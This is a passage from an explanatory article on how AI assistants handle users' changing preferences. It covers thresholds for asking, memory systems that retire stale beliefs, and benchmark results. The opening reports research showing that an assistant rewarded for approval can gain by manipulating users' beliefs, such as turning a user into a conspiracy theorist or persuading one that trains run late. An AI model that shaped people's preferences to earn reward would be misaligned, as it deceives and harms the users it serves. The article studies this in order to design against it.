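From the third step onwards, the total is positive, so the best strategy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, even though nobody told the system to manipulate him. The system collects more reward from a person who likes what it does, and it takes only one bad step to create such a person. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases with two states of mind, that influence becomes optimal over a long enough period if it raises the average reward by more than a fixed margin.

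An assistant trained to win the approval of a user who wants direct trains could book them, or it could convince her that they are always late. Either would lead her to reject fewer bookings, so a reward based on approval alone wouldn't distinguish between them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead:

| Objective | Whose standards judge the assistant's actions | Main problem |
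|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier wishes, so influence can pay off in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old wishes and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving the person's wishes beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
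| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves the natural course of their wishes unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of wishes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wishes the person could reach, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

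Judging everything by the user's initial wishes fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial wishes pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10. Making the system plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, but not the incentive to show people clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and reduces trust only later.

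ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, but in the savings case it favours the user's July self, because it compares each outcome with one in which nobody enforces her commitment. Without an assistant, she could have withdrawn her money at any time. If her July self would rather have had no assistant than be refused, refusal fails the test. Releasing the money passes, because even by her January standards she is no worse off than if nobody had been holding it.

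These examples are small and use numbers chosen to make a point, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very conservative systems or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

Later work has taken up the second option. Kanwal and Tran want alignment research to govern how AI systems affect the way preferences develop. Changes in preferences should be coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in good information and protected from manipulation, and should leave people with more power to act under uncertainty. These conditions would help with Bob, who might endorse his new beliefs on reflection even though they rest on falsehoods. But the conditions can conflict, and then someone has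 to decide which matters most. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations rather than one user, focusing on how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and a changing environment.

### Recording what the assistant did before the change

A drift detector should therefore record what the assistant did before a change, as well as the change itself. For the train user, the log would include the trains the assistant showed her and their order, the trains it left out, and anything it said for or against any of them. A test such as CUSUM gives a rough date for the change, so an auditor can look at the weeks before it.

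Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant that always proposes the cheap train may therefore help create the preference it reports, even without persuading the user. In the self-confirming loop described earlier, the assistant was wrong about what she wanted, whereas here its belief becomes true because it acted on it.

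An assistant's behavior before a user's wishes changed didn't necessarily cause the change. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's wishes develop with the AI and how they would have developed had it done nothing. Nobody can observe both for the same user, but a company can compare groups. Suppose it randomly assigns some users to see only the assistant's first choice of train and others to see two trains, and within six months 12% of the first group and 8% of the second lose interest in direct trains. Showing only one train then accounts for about a third of the changes in the first group, but the comparison doesn't show which users changed because of it.

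If the assistant appears from the log to have contributed to a change in what the user wants, it still shouldn't overrule her, because the new wish may be sincere and she may be glad of it. But it can show her the other option again without recommending either, and the company shouldn't count her new satisfaction as proof that the assistant serves her well.

The direction of a change is also informative. The knee operation lowered her acceptance of cheap connections from 90% to 70%, but an assistant rewarded for approval has an incentive to change her so that she accepts more. A detector that looks only for a rise in rejections would miss such a change, so a builder also has to test for unexplained rises in acceptance, particularly after the assistant changes what it shows or recommends.

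## When to ask the user

Asking the train user is the quickest way to find out whether she still tolerates changing trains. But every question takes some of her time and patience, and an assistant with hundreds of beliefs about her can't keep asking about all of them. It needs a rule for deciding which doubts are worth asking her about.

### A threshold for asking

Let p be the probability that a belief is stale, L the user's loss if the assistant acts on it when it is stale, and C what a question costs her in time and annoyance. Acting without asking has an expected loss of p × L. Asking first and then following her answer costs only C. The assistant should therefore ask when

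p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Suppose the assistant is about to buy the user a non-refundable 60-euro ticket, which will be wasted if she can't manage the connections. A question annoys her as much as losing 2 euros would, so the assistant should ask once the chance that its belief is out of date reaches 2 / 60, or 3.3%. At a change rate of 20% a year, that happens about 55 days after she last confirmed the belief. If a mistake would cost her only 5 euros, the threshold is 40%, which takes about 2.3 years to reach.

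The table shows how long after the last confirmation a 2-euro question becomes worthwhile, for three of the change rates used earlier.

| Loss from a mistake | Threshold | At 3% a year | At 20% a year | At 80% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 euros | 3.3% | 1.1 years | 55 days | 8 days |
| 20 euros | 10% | 3.5 years | 6 months | 24 days |
| 5 euros | 40% | 17 years | 2.3 years | 4 months |

Other evidence can make asking worthwhile much sooner. After six months without confirmation, the belief about changing trains has a 10.6% chance of being stale, which justifies asking if a mistake would cost more than about 19 euros. Her question about station lifts raised that chance to 54%, so asking is now justified if a mistake would cost more than 3.70 euros. Even if a drift detector's alarms are right only 27% of the time, an alarm justifies asking when a mistake would cost more than 7.40 euros.

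The loss also depends on which way the belief could be wrong. An outdated note that a user has an allergy usually does little harm, but an outdated note that she has none can be dangerous. If acting on the second note when it is wrong is as bad as losing 10,000 euros, the assistant should ask once the chance that the note is outdated reaches 0.02%. Even at a change rate of 1% a year, that takes only about a week, so in practice the assistant should ask every time.

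### When the simple rule needs adjusting

The rule assumes that her answer is accurate. If a question reveals only half of stale beliefs, it prevents only half of the expected loss. The threshold for the 60-euro ticket then doubles to 6.7%, and the chance that the belief is stale takes 113 days to reach it.

The rule also assumes that the assistant would otherwise act on the old belief, when it could act on the suspected new wish instead. Let M be the loss from doing that when the old belief still holds. A question is then worthwhile only if it beats both alternatives:

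C / L < p < 1 − C / M

If an unnecessary direct train costs her 20 euros, the assistant should ask when p is between 3.3% and 90%. Above 90%, the expected loss from not asking is smaller than the cost of the question, although the assistant may still need her approval to spend the money. If both mistakes cost only 3 euros, the assistant should not ask at any value of p. Mistakes about answer length are similarly minor, so if the assistant is unsure whether she still likes short answers, it should try a longer one.

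Finally, the formula counts only one decision, but the user's answer also helps with later ones. If a 5-euro mistake would recur over ten bookings before anybody noticed, the total loss would be 50 euros. The threshold would then fall from 40% to 4%, and a question would become worthwhile after 67 days instead of 2.3 years. This calculation is more realistic for someone who takes three trains a week.

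### Wording that doesn't invite a yes

A yes-or-no question such as "Still fine with changing trains?" is easy to answer, but it encourages the user to say yes. A user in a hurry may agree to end the conversation, or because she is thinking of the fare and not the stairs at the station. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal agents, includes a similar question. A simulated user remarks that fruit teas taste too sweet lately and only watermelon is still refreshing. The assistant asks whether to prioritise watermelon from now on, and the user says yes. This yes reflects a real change in preference because the researchers had decided on the change beforehand. A real user might say yes out of politeness, and the assistant could then keep choosing watermelon tea for months.

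Such a yes can be weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the belief about changing trains is stale. The user says yes 95% of the time if the belief still holds, and 40% of the time if it is stale. Her yes then lowers the chance of staleness only to 15%, about the same as for a belief nobody has confirmed for nine months, so an assistant that resets a belief's age to zero after every yes will trust it too much. An open question, such as what matters most to her on this trip, takes more effort to answer. But if only 5% of people whose wishes had changed still gave the old answer, that answer would lower the chance to 2%.

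As a compromise, the assistant can show her both trains with their prices and ask which she wants. She can answer in one word, and neither option is the default. Her choice may apply only to this trip, so the assistant has to ask separately whether to do the same in future. It doesn't need to mention her knee. She asked about exercises in another conversation and may not want to read about them in a message about trains.

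### Timing, grouping and reversible actions

An assistant can ask the user about a belief when it needs it, or save its doubts for a periodic review. If it asks when it needs the belief, the user has the actual journey in mind, and the assistant never asks about beliefs that make no difference. But she may be asleep or in a meeting. A review every few months interrupts her less, but she has to judge an entry such as "fine with changes" without a particular journey in mind, and she may approve the whole list without reading it carefully.

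In June 2026, Google was working on a way for users to review the information Gemini has about them, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026). Tapping a new option in the settings would prompt Gemini to list that information and offer to correct it. This would mainly help users who already think to check.

An assistant can ask sooner if it adds the question to a message that already contains one. Suppose that 1.50 of the 2-euro cost of asking is for interrupting her and 0.50 is for the effort of answering. A second question in the same message then adds only 0.50, so the threshold for a 5-euro mistake falls from 40% to 10%. The belief reaches that threshold in about six months instead of 2.3 years. Some assistants already interrupt their users regularly. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, asks for approval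 before it makes a purchase or sends an email, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Adding a question to such a request would be little extra trouble for the user. The approval alone is weak evidence that the belief still holds, though, because someone who approves a 39-euro ticket may have looked at the price and the departure time but not at the number of changes.

If she can't answer before the fare goes up, the assistant can take a reversible action and ask her at the same time. Suppose a ticket she can cancel until the evening costs 4 euros more, or 6 euros counting the question. Buying the non-refundable ticket on a belief with a 10.6% chance of being stale has an expected loss of 6.40 euros, so the two options are almost equal. After her question about lifts, the expected loss rises to 32 euros, and the cancellable ticket is clearly better. If she confirmed the belief a month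 ago, the expected loss is only 1.10 euros, and the assistant should buy the cheaper ticket. The assistant still has to ask when it buys the cancellable ticket, because a user who doesn't notice the mistake won't cancel.

### Whether assistants ask when they should

*VitaBench 2.0*, published in May 2026, shows that language models often fail at tasks that require them to gather more information before acting. The researchers wrote profiles for 56 simulated users, with more than 2,000 preferences in all, and a language model generated each user's conversations, searches and orders. Between tasks, users gain new preferences, and old ones change or stop applying. The agent has to infer the users' preferences from this history while it uses 66 tools to order deliveries, book services or arrange travel.

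Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the models tested, completing 50.3% of the tasks on average when it could read the full history. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of the tasks. When it had to rely on its own notes, its average fell to 45.4%.

Some tasks leave out a fact that the agent needs. In one, a user who tolerates strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon orders a coffee for a meeting without giving the time, so the agent should ask when the meeting is. Other tasks require the agent to look something up instead of asking. Claude models scored 27.4 on these two kinds of task together, compared with 46.0 on ordinary personalised tasks. DeepSeek models scored 27.8 and 44.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to recognise gaps in their knowledge and proceed anyway.

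The gap between the scores may exaggerate this failure. An agent can also fail the coffee task by forgetting the rule about caffeine, or by ordering the wrong drink after asking the right question. Even when given the user's true preferences, Claude models scored only 51.2, so applying preferences was hard in itself. Counting how often the agents asked would separate these causes. Needless questions matter too, but the criteria given for the coffee task check only the drink and the delivery address, so an agent could meet them after asking ten unnecessary questions.

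The coffee task is also too easy to test for stale beliefs, because the missing time leaves a visible gap, whereas the January entry supplies a wrong answer. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the same limitation. The system, PersonalAgent, is trained to check its stored profile before answering and to ask the user if it finds no relevant preference. On dialogues whose profiles were insufficient, it reached an accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 34.7% for the same model without this training. But "fine with changes" is a relevant preference, so the assistant would find it and book the train without asking.

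### Remembering how someone likes to be asked

The assistant also needs to remember how each user feels about being asked, because some people mind questions more than others. If a question annoys a user as much as losing 10 euros, the threshold for asking about the 60-euro ticket rises from 3.3% to 17%, and the assistant should wait ten months before asking instead of 55 days.

In October 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?*. They studied "interaction preferences", such as how much an assistant should explain, when it may act alone and how it should ask for missing information. They modelled four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, changing names and places so that language models wouldn't recognise the characters. Each user had 14 such preferences, with separate settings for work and private life.

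The assistant had 99 sessions with each user over four simulated months. The users never stated the settings outright, so the assistant had to learn them from the users' reactions. In five of the sessions, the user changed one setting because of a consequence of something the assistant had done, as someone might insist on approving every message after one went out too early.

At the end, assistants without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, averaged over four language models, compared with 45.2% expected from random choice. Assistants that kept a running file of notes and always read all of it reached 59.2%. Three systems that search stored memories for relevant entries stayed at about 50%. The size of the file's advantage is uncertain because there were only four users (95% interval: 3.9 to 15.6 points).

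For settings that changed, the researchers counted a success only if the assistant chose correctly both before and after the change. The file of notes raised the success rate from 11.2% to 25.4%. If these settings were typical, two independent random guesses would both be right about 20% of the time, so 25.4% would be only slightly better than chance. Assistants without memory do worse than chance because they tend to repeat the same default, which can't be right both times.

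The systems that search for memories rarely found anything useful. In a sample of what the models read before choosing, these systems supplied an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the file did so in 60 of 111. The cause is probably weak matching, as with the note about the knee operation, since a complaint about an unwanted reminder has little in common with the next task.

When Li and colleagues put the correct setting directly in the prompt, the models chose it at least 96% of the time. A builder should therefore include a short note in every prompt on how the user likes to be asked, and mark whether it applies to work or private life. The file often lacked that distinction. For example, one user wanted to handle private tasks one at a time, and the assistant applied this to work too.

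Even a correct note doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. Two of the settings for gathering missing information, "Iterative" and "Structured", were among the five that models followed worst after choosing them correctly. The models mostly asked too little and made assumptions about the missing facts.

### What users can see, correct and delete

If users kept their own profiles current, the assistant would have to ask much less. The four large consumer assistants all let users influence what the assistant remembers, but in different ways.

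| Assistant | What users can see | How they correct it | How they delete it | Dates or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details, or a list of saved memories | Edit the summary or the entry, or tell ChatGPT | Delete the entry and every source that contains the information | The summary changes as time passes; saved memories stay until the user deletes them |
| Claude | A list of topics that they can open and read | Edit the topic, or tell Claude | Delete the topic, since deleting the chat leaves it in place | The help page describes neither |
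| Gemini | A list of saved information | Edit the entry, or correct Gemini in the chat | Delete the entry; for facts from a connected app, delete the chats and disconnect the app | Past activity disappears after 18 months by default; the help page describes no expiry for saved entries |
| Muse | A record of what it has done and plans to do | The launch post describes no editing | Tell it to "forget" something | The launch post describes neither |

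Claude's list is the easiest to check for a stale belief because it holds everything Claude remembers in short files, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. ChatGPT's summary is less complete. OpenAI explains that the summary's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a piece of information without deleting its source. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a label that usually appears under replies based on saved information but sometimes appears by mistake. Muse's record covers its actions, so a user could find the ticket there without learning which belief led to it.

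None of these controls drops a belief because it has probably stopped being true. OpenAI's background process comes closest, but OpenAI's examples are plans with a date, such as a trip in July. A belief such as "fine with changes" has no date after which it is obviously wrong. Some users can sort ChatGPT's saved memories by recency. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* reports that topics a user no longer mentions move down the list but stay in it.

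The 18-month limit that Google sets for Gemini activity depends only on age. If 20% of beliefs changed each year, 28% would be stale by then. A single limit therefore leaves many stale beliefs in use for a year or more, and then removes the evidence for many that are still correct. A smaller product, the AI assistant of the file service Files.com, has an "Automatic Expiration" rule for the memories themselves, according to its help page, *Memory*.

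### What to leave to users

A user can correct a belief only if she knows the assistant holds it. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* advises people to correct Gemini on the spot if a response feels off. That works for a mistake about a window seat, but a cheap and valid itinerary doesn't feel off. Even if she opens the list of saved beliefs, "cheapest fare, fine with changes" looks like a reasonable description of her, and she may miss the connection to her knee, as the assistant did. She also can't check beliefs that exist only in a model's weights or that the model infers during a conversation.

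OpenAI's experience suggests that few people reliably keep an assistant's memories up to date. The technology site Thurrott quotes the company as saying that its earlier saved memories often went stale and "relied on users to manually manage updates". Users are in a better position to decide which topics the assistant may store, how often it may interrupt them, and what the correct belief is once they suspect an error.

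The assistant can lead the user to suspect that a belief is out of date without asking a question, by stating the belief when it acts on it: "I chose the train with two changes because you told me in January that changes are fine." Suppose reading this costs her 0.20 euros and half of the users whose wishes have changed will object in time. If a mistake costs 5 euros, the notice becomes worthwhile when the chance that the belief is out of date reaches 8%, which takes about four and a half months. A question would become worthwhile only after 2.3 years. The assistant has to store the date with the belief, because the date helps her see that she made the remark before her operation.

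## Making the correction reach the assistant's behaviour

Suppose the train user replies that she would rather not change trains at the moment, and the assistant saves a note. Its next booking may still have two changes, because the January entry, "cheapest fare, fine with changes", is still stored and matches a request for a train about as well as the new note does. A language model that receives both has to work out which one applies. The correction also doesn't cover hotel stairs or the walk to the station, where her knee matters just as much.

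### Old and new entries side by side

Chao and colleagues traced how new information is handled by LightMem, which did best of the existing memory systems on STALE, their test of implicit conflicts. When LightMem stores something new, it retrieves related older entries and checks whether they need an update. The outdated entry was among the top three retrieved in 60.5% of the 400 scenarios (about 242), but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries (about 8) as needing an update.

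The old and new entries then stay in memory together. When the researchers asked directly whether the old state still held, LightMem's search returned the new information in its top 20 results 77.5% of the time, but ranked the old information first in 88.2% of searches and the new in 5.2%. Even with the new information in the results, 56.1% of answers were wrong, and 99.0% were wrong when the question presupposed the old state. For ordinary requests, which mention neither state, the old entry came first only 25.5% of the time, but 78.6% of answers failed even when the search had returned the new information. So better ranking alone would not solve the problem. LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably fail less often.

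Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with MemSyco-Bench, which tests whether assistants rely too much on what they remember. They ran the memory systems Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem with the small model Qwen3-8B, and 61% to 62% of all errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. One task requires the model to follow a preference that has replaced an earlier one. With Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when the search returned only the new preference and 26% when it returned both. The two groups contain different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

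A memory system can make an assistant more likely to act on stale beliefs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it read the whole dialogue, but in 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

Warnings in the prompt are a poor remedy. Xiang and colleagues found that instructing the model to use memory only when appropriate helped when a memory conflicted with objective evidence, but lowered performance by 13% to 21% on tasks that called for personalisation. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made results worse on average with every memory system they tested, apparently because the model defended the answer that the memory had already shaped.

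### A verdict when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues responded with CUPMEM, a prototype that settles the conflict when new information comes in, before anyone asks a question. It sorts beliefs about the user into domains and, within them, slots for particular attributes. After each conversation, it works in four steps:

1. It extracts whatever may have changed about the user.
2. It collects older entries that the change could affect. These are the entries in the same slot, the entries in other slots that a language model considers affected, and a limited number from a search of the whole store.
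3. A language model gives each of these entries a verdict: keep, stale, replace or unknown. "Unknown" means that the old value is no longer safe to use, but nothing has established a new one.
4. When a request arrives, the assistant treats only active entries as current. Stale entries count as history, and the assistant rejects any premise that depends on a stale or unresolved belief.

The train user's question about exercises after her operation would go into a health slot. CUPMEM would find the January entry only if step 2 flagged travel as an affected area. The best verdict is probably "unknown", since she may be climbing stairs again within weeks. That verdict stops the assistant from booking journeys with two changes by default, without committing it to direct trains permanently.

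With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall share of correct answers on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%.

| Question | One attribute: plain model | One attribute: CUPMEM | Propagated: plain model | Propagated: CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old state | 30 | 91 | 9.5 | 89 |
| Presupposes the old state | 0 | 78 | 0 | 75 |
| Ordinary request | 11 | 32 | 1.5 | 43 |

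CUPMEM helped most when the status of an entry nearly decides the answer. If someone asks whether the user still cycles to work, marking the cycling entry "stale" is enough. For an ordinary request, such as how to get to tomorrow's meeting, the model has to infer that the user's current state affects the plan, and it did so less than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on such requests without any memory system, so GPT-4o-mini, the model used with CUPMEM, may explain part of the weakness, and testing CUPMEM with a stronger model would show how much.

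Since STALE has no scenarios without a change, the 68.0% also doesn't show how many valid beliefs CUPMEM would retire.

### Following the consequences to other beliefs

A system that checks every belief affected by a change also needs a way to stop, or one remark about a knee could make it discard much of what it has recorded about the user. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a method called StateGraph in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. In their example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at three o'clock is feasible, and the assistant plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts only the first belief, but the review's feasibility and the plan to schedule it both depended on that belief.

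StateGraph looks for pairs of beliefs that might depend on each other, for example because they concern the same event or because the user linked them with "because" or "so". For each pair, a language model judges whether the second belief would still hold if the first no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. If the second would fail, the dependency is strict. If the first contributed to the second but its loss wouldn't refute the second, the dependency is weak. If the second is unaffected, there is no dependency, however similar the topics are.

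When a belief fails, StateGraph follows the dependencies outward. It invalidates a strictly dependent belief only after checking that no independent support remains. A weakly dependent belief without other support becomes uncertain, and StateGraph doesn't follow the chain beyond it. Here is how the method might treat the train user's beliefs once "climbs stairs without trouble" has failed:

| Belief | Result | Reason |
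|---|---|---|
| Does not mind changing trains | Stale | Changing trains usually means stairs |
| Takes a hotel room on any floor | Stale where there is no lift | She would have to climb to it |
| Reaches the platform five minutes before departure | Uncertain | She may need longer, depending on the station |
| Prefers early trains | Current | She liked walking to the station before the traffic, but early trains are also cheaper |
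| Prefers the quiet carriage | Current | It has nothing to do with her knee |

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 50 cases they wrote, measuring how accurately each system identified the dependent beliefs that should be invalidated. StateGraph reached an F1 score of 79.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 for their own reimplementation of CUPMEM. The gap was wider for beliefs further from the change. The scores were 82.7 and 75.8 for beliefs one step away, and 75.1 and 49.1 for those three or more steps away. StateGraph's rate of wrongly invalidated beliefs was 5.2%, but it rose to 19.0% without the counterfactual question and to 25.0% when the system invalidated every dependent belief it reached.

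This is early evidence, because the researchers designed the cases around the problem that their method addresses. On STALE, StateGraph scored 52.0%, about the same as the reimplemented CUPMEM at 51.7%. Both runs used a different model and measure from the original test, so neither score is comparable with the 68.0%. In the 50 cases, the candidate search found only 62.5% of the true dependencies, and the counterfactual question can't recover the ones it missed. Wang and colleagues also left out their results on actions because their records were incomplete, so we don't know whether an assistant with StateGraph would cancel the Friday review more reliably.

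### What a corrected record should contain

Once the system has decided whether an entry is still current, it has to record the decision in a form the assistant can use. In HabitusMem's format of claim, evidence, scope and status, the January entry could become "accepts changes of train; evidence: a remark in January and thirty bookings; scope: trips she pays for herself; status: superseded in August". Whenever the history or the request changes, a small trained model writes new records from the raw history and passes on only those relevant to the request.

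Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on PersonaMem-v2, a set of questions about long histories with changing preferences. A large Qwen model answered 53.7% of the questions correctly with HabitusMem, 48.9% with the next best compact memory, and 56.9% when it read the full history.

The additional fields explain little of this. A version trained to write plain bullet points, without evidence, scope or status, was only 1.3 points less accurate with the Qwen model and 1.9 with a DeepSeek model. On the delivery and travel tasks of VitaBench 2.0, described in the previous section, the plain version succeeded in all four attempts more often (17.3% against 13.1% with Qwen), although its average success rate was slightly lower. Accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell much more, from 53.7% to about 40%, when the researchers hid the request from the model that writes the records. The fields are still useful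 for an auditor who wants to know why the assistant believes something, and for a program that filters out superseded entries, but a builder shouldn't expect a label alone to change the assistant's bookings.

*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory that stores changes as records alongside ordinary facts. Each record holds the old state, the new state, the type of change, the reason and the date the new state takes effect. For the train user, the record would link "accepts changes" to "wants direct trains", with the knee operation as the reason and July as the date. A search that finds either state can follow the link to the other, so the model doesn't have to infer how two separate notes relate.

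On the shorter histories of PersonaMem, an earlier version of the same test series, the system answered 69.3% of questions correctly with the larger of two Qwen models, compared with 64.4% for the next best memory system. On longer histories it led by 64.7% to 61.6%. Its lead there was largest on questions that apply known preferences to a new situation, at 73.7% to 68.4%. Choosing a hotel after an operation is a task of this kind. On the 689 questions about a user's latest preference, however, the system scored 69.2%, while Zep, a rival system, scored 70.5%. Recording the transition seems to help a model apply a change more than identify the newest value.

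The method can also miss changes that start in another part of the user's life. It sorts each message by topic and looks for a change only when a message fits an existing topic but mentions different things. A message that fits no existing topic starts a new one and isn't checked for a change. A first question about knee exercises would probably start a new topic in this way. A builder who wants transition records for such cases would need to combine them with a search across topics, such as CUPMEM's.

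### Revoking a belief, and the comparison with no memory

All these systems retire a belief because of what the user says. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, instead count how often experience confirms or contradicts it. Each belief has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value. If s observations support the value and f contradict it, its estimated reliability is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

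TEPA revokes the belief if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the belief's recent success rate falls below 0.34 with at least three outcomes. It archives revoked beliefs and can restore them if later evidence supports them again.

The second condition is essential when a belief has a long record. If the train user had accepted 30 cheap connections before her operation, q would fall below 0.3 only after 72 rejections. With a recent window of three outcomes, two rejections are enough. But a user who still accepts 90% of proposals has a 2.8% chance of rejecting at least two of any three, so a short window brings back the false alarms of the statistical tests.

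A variant, TEPA-Full, also tests a new belief before using it. By default it runs three trials: a task where the belief should help, one where it might do harm, and one in an unrelated area that it should not affect. The belief becomes active if at least 60% of the trials succeed, including one where it should help. For the belief "wants direct trains", the assistant could check in a dry run that it now picks the direct train to Lyon, still books an ordinary seat, and recommends the same restaurants as before.

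Zhou and colleagues tested the system on simulated users whose preferences changed over time. After a full reversal, a memory that kept every entry active succeeded 13.8% of the time, TEPA-Full 87.2%, and an assistant with no memory at all 83.7%. They measure the harm as

pollution = (success without memory − success with memory) / success without memory

This value is 0.84 for the memory that kept everything, so stale preferences made the assistant lose 84% of the success it could have had with no memory.

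TEPA-Full scored 73 points higher than the append-only memory. Over the whole test, including the periods when preferences were stable, it differed from the version without memory by only 0.2 points. Any test of a repair therefore needs a version without memory, because otherwise it may only show that the repair undoes damage the memory caused.

Memory was much more valuable in another simulation, where the assistant had to learn which software tool currently worked. After a reversal, the assistant succeeded 30.9% of the time with no memory, 21.0% with the append-only memory and 95.0% with TEPA. A default guess was usually right about the preferences but not about the tools. The train user's case is somewhere in between, since an assistant that knew nothing about her might well show her both trains.

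Both simulations used fixed rules instead of a language model, and the system received clean keys. In real conversations, it would first have to recognise that a remark about a knee belongs under the same key as changes of train.

### Checking the draft against what has changed

A model can draft an unsuitable answer even when its memory of the user is correct. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, August 2026) examines why this is hard to catch afterwards. Most checking methods list the claims in a draft and verify each one, but a draft can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. For example, an itinerary with two transfers may rely on the user being able to climb stairs. If the user no longer can, every claim in the itinerary is still true, because it never says that they can.

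When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the stale assumption in 88% of cases where the question was about the old state, and in all cases where the question presupposed that state. For ordinary requests, it did so in only 38% of cases. Giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered that rate to 13%.

Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, therefore starts by listing what has changed about the user, then checks for each change whether the draft fits the current state. In the train example, it would check whether the itinerary suits a traveller for whom "stairs have been painful since July". A program lets a change trigger a rewrite only if it comes with one quotation for the old state and one for the new. Each quotation must come from a single memory entry, and the entry with the new state must be the later one. The system can then rewrite the answer, tell the user briefly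 what it has taken into account, or answer and ask for confirmation.

On STALE, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, accuracy was 39.5% with retrieval alone, 68.6% with an earlier version of the auditor and 73.6% with the full system. On ordinary requests, the full system raised accuracy over the earlier version from 72.5% to 80.5% for conflicts about one attribute and from 60.0% to 75.5% for propagated conflicts. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the list of verified changes, scored 69.2% overall, so most of the improvement over the earlier version comes from the list, not the additional computation.

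These scores on ordinary requests are much higher than CUPMEM's 32% and 43%, but the two systems used different models to write the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 already handled 63.5% and 49.0% of these requests with retrieval alone.

The results on other tests were weaker. On 120 questions from *HorizonBench*, the system raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, but the control without the list reached 41.7%. The memory in this test also already stated what had changed. There was no gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

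Unlike most work on the subject, the study also measured over-correction. On a set of cases with known answers, the full system detected 87.5% of true changes and wrongly declared a current belief stale in at most 5% of cases in any category. Its questions were a bigger problem. Three language models judged 162 rewrites that only added a request for confirmation, and rated between 56% and 94% of the questions unnecessary. A version that made repairs but asked nothing scored 72.3% on STALE and rewrote 3% of the answers that needed no correction, compared with 80% for the full system. Sun and He recommend this version wherever needless questions are a serious problem.

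The program that checks the quotations confirms their source and order, but not their meaning. When the researchers gave it 290 pairs in which the later statement didn't replace the earlier one, it accepted all of them. The user's remark about her brother's knee operation could also pass.

### Testing answers, not search results

A builder who has repaired a memory system might check whether it now returns the current belief first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading. Its main results cover 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and each question asks for the current value. These are public facts from Wikidata, the open database behind Wikipedia, not facts about users. Each new value is also stated explicitly, so the test doesn't require the kind of inference needed in the knee operation example.

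An ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first on 53.0% of the queries. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first on 92.5% of them. But when the model Qwen2.5-14B answered from the top five results without seeing their dates, the sorting lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. The accuracy of another model, GLM-4.6, rose slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Murshed then compared two policies that returned the same first result on all 468 queries. One kept the old versions, which could appear in places two to five, and the other overwrote them. Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with the first policy and 98.3% with the second, a difference of 65.6 points. For GLM-4.6 the difference was 29.5 points. Since the first result was the same, the rest of the list must have caused the difference.

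Showing the year next to each fact almost closed the gap, and Qwen2.5-14B then reached 98.3% with both policies. For explicit changes, a builder can therefore keep old versions as long as the model is given reliable dates. Dates won't be enough for the train user, because they show that her question about exercises is newer than "fine with changes" but not that it is relevant to trains.

Some systems record a correction but don't use it. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a network, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. On a sample of 150 facts, the default search returned the current version first 34.7% of the time. When Murshed made the search put valid facts first, that rose to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

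A test should also confirm that the current version of a fact is still among the results. In a reimplementation of ERASE, a method that rewrites or deletes stored facts when new ones arrive, a smaller model removed so much that no version remained for 13.3% of the facts. Such a system would do well on a test that only checks whether outdated entries are gone.

### An acceptance test for the train example

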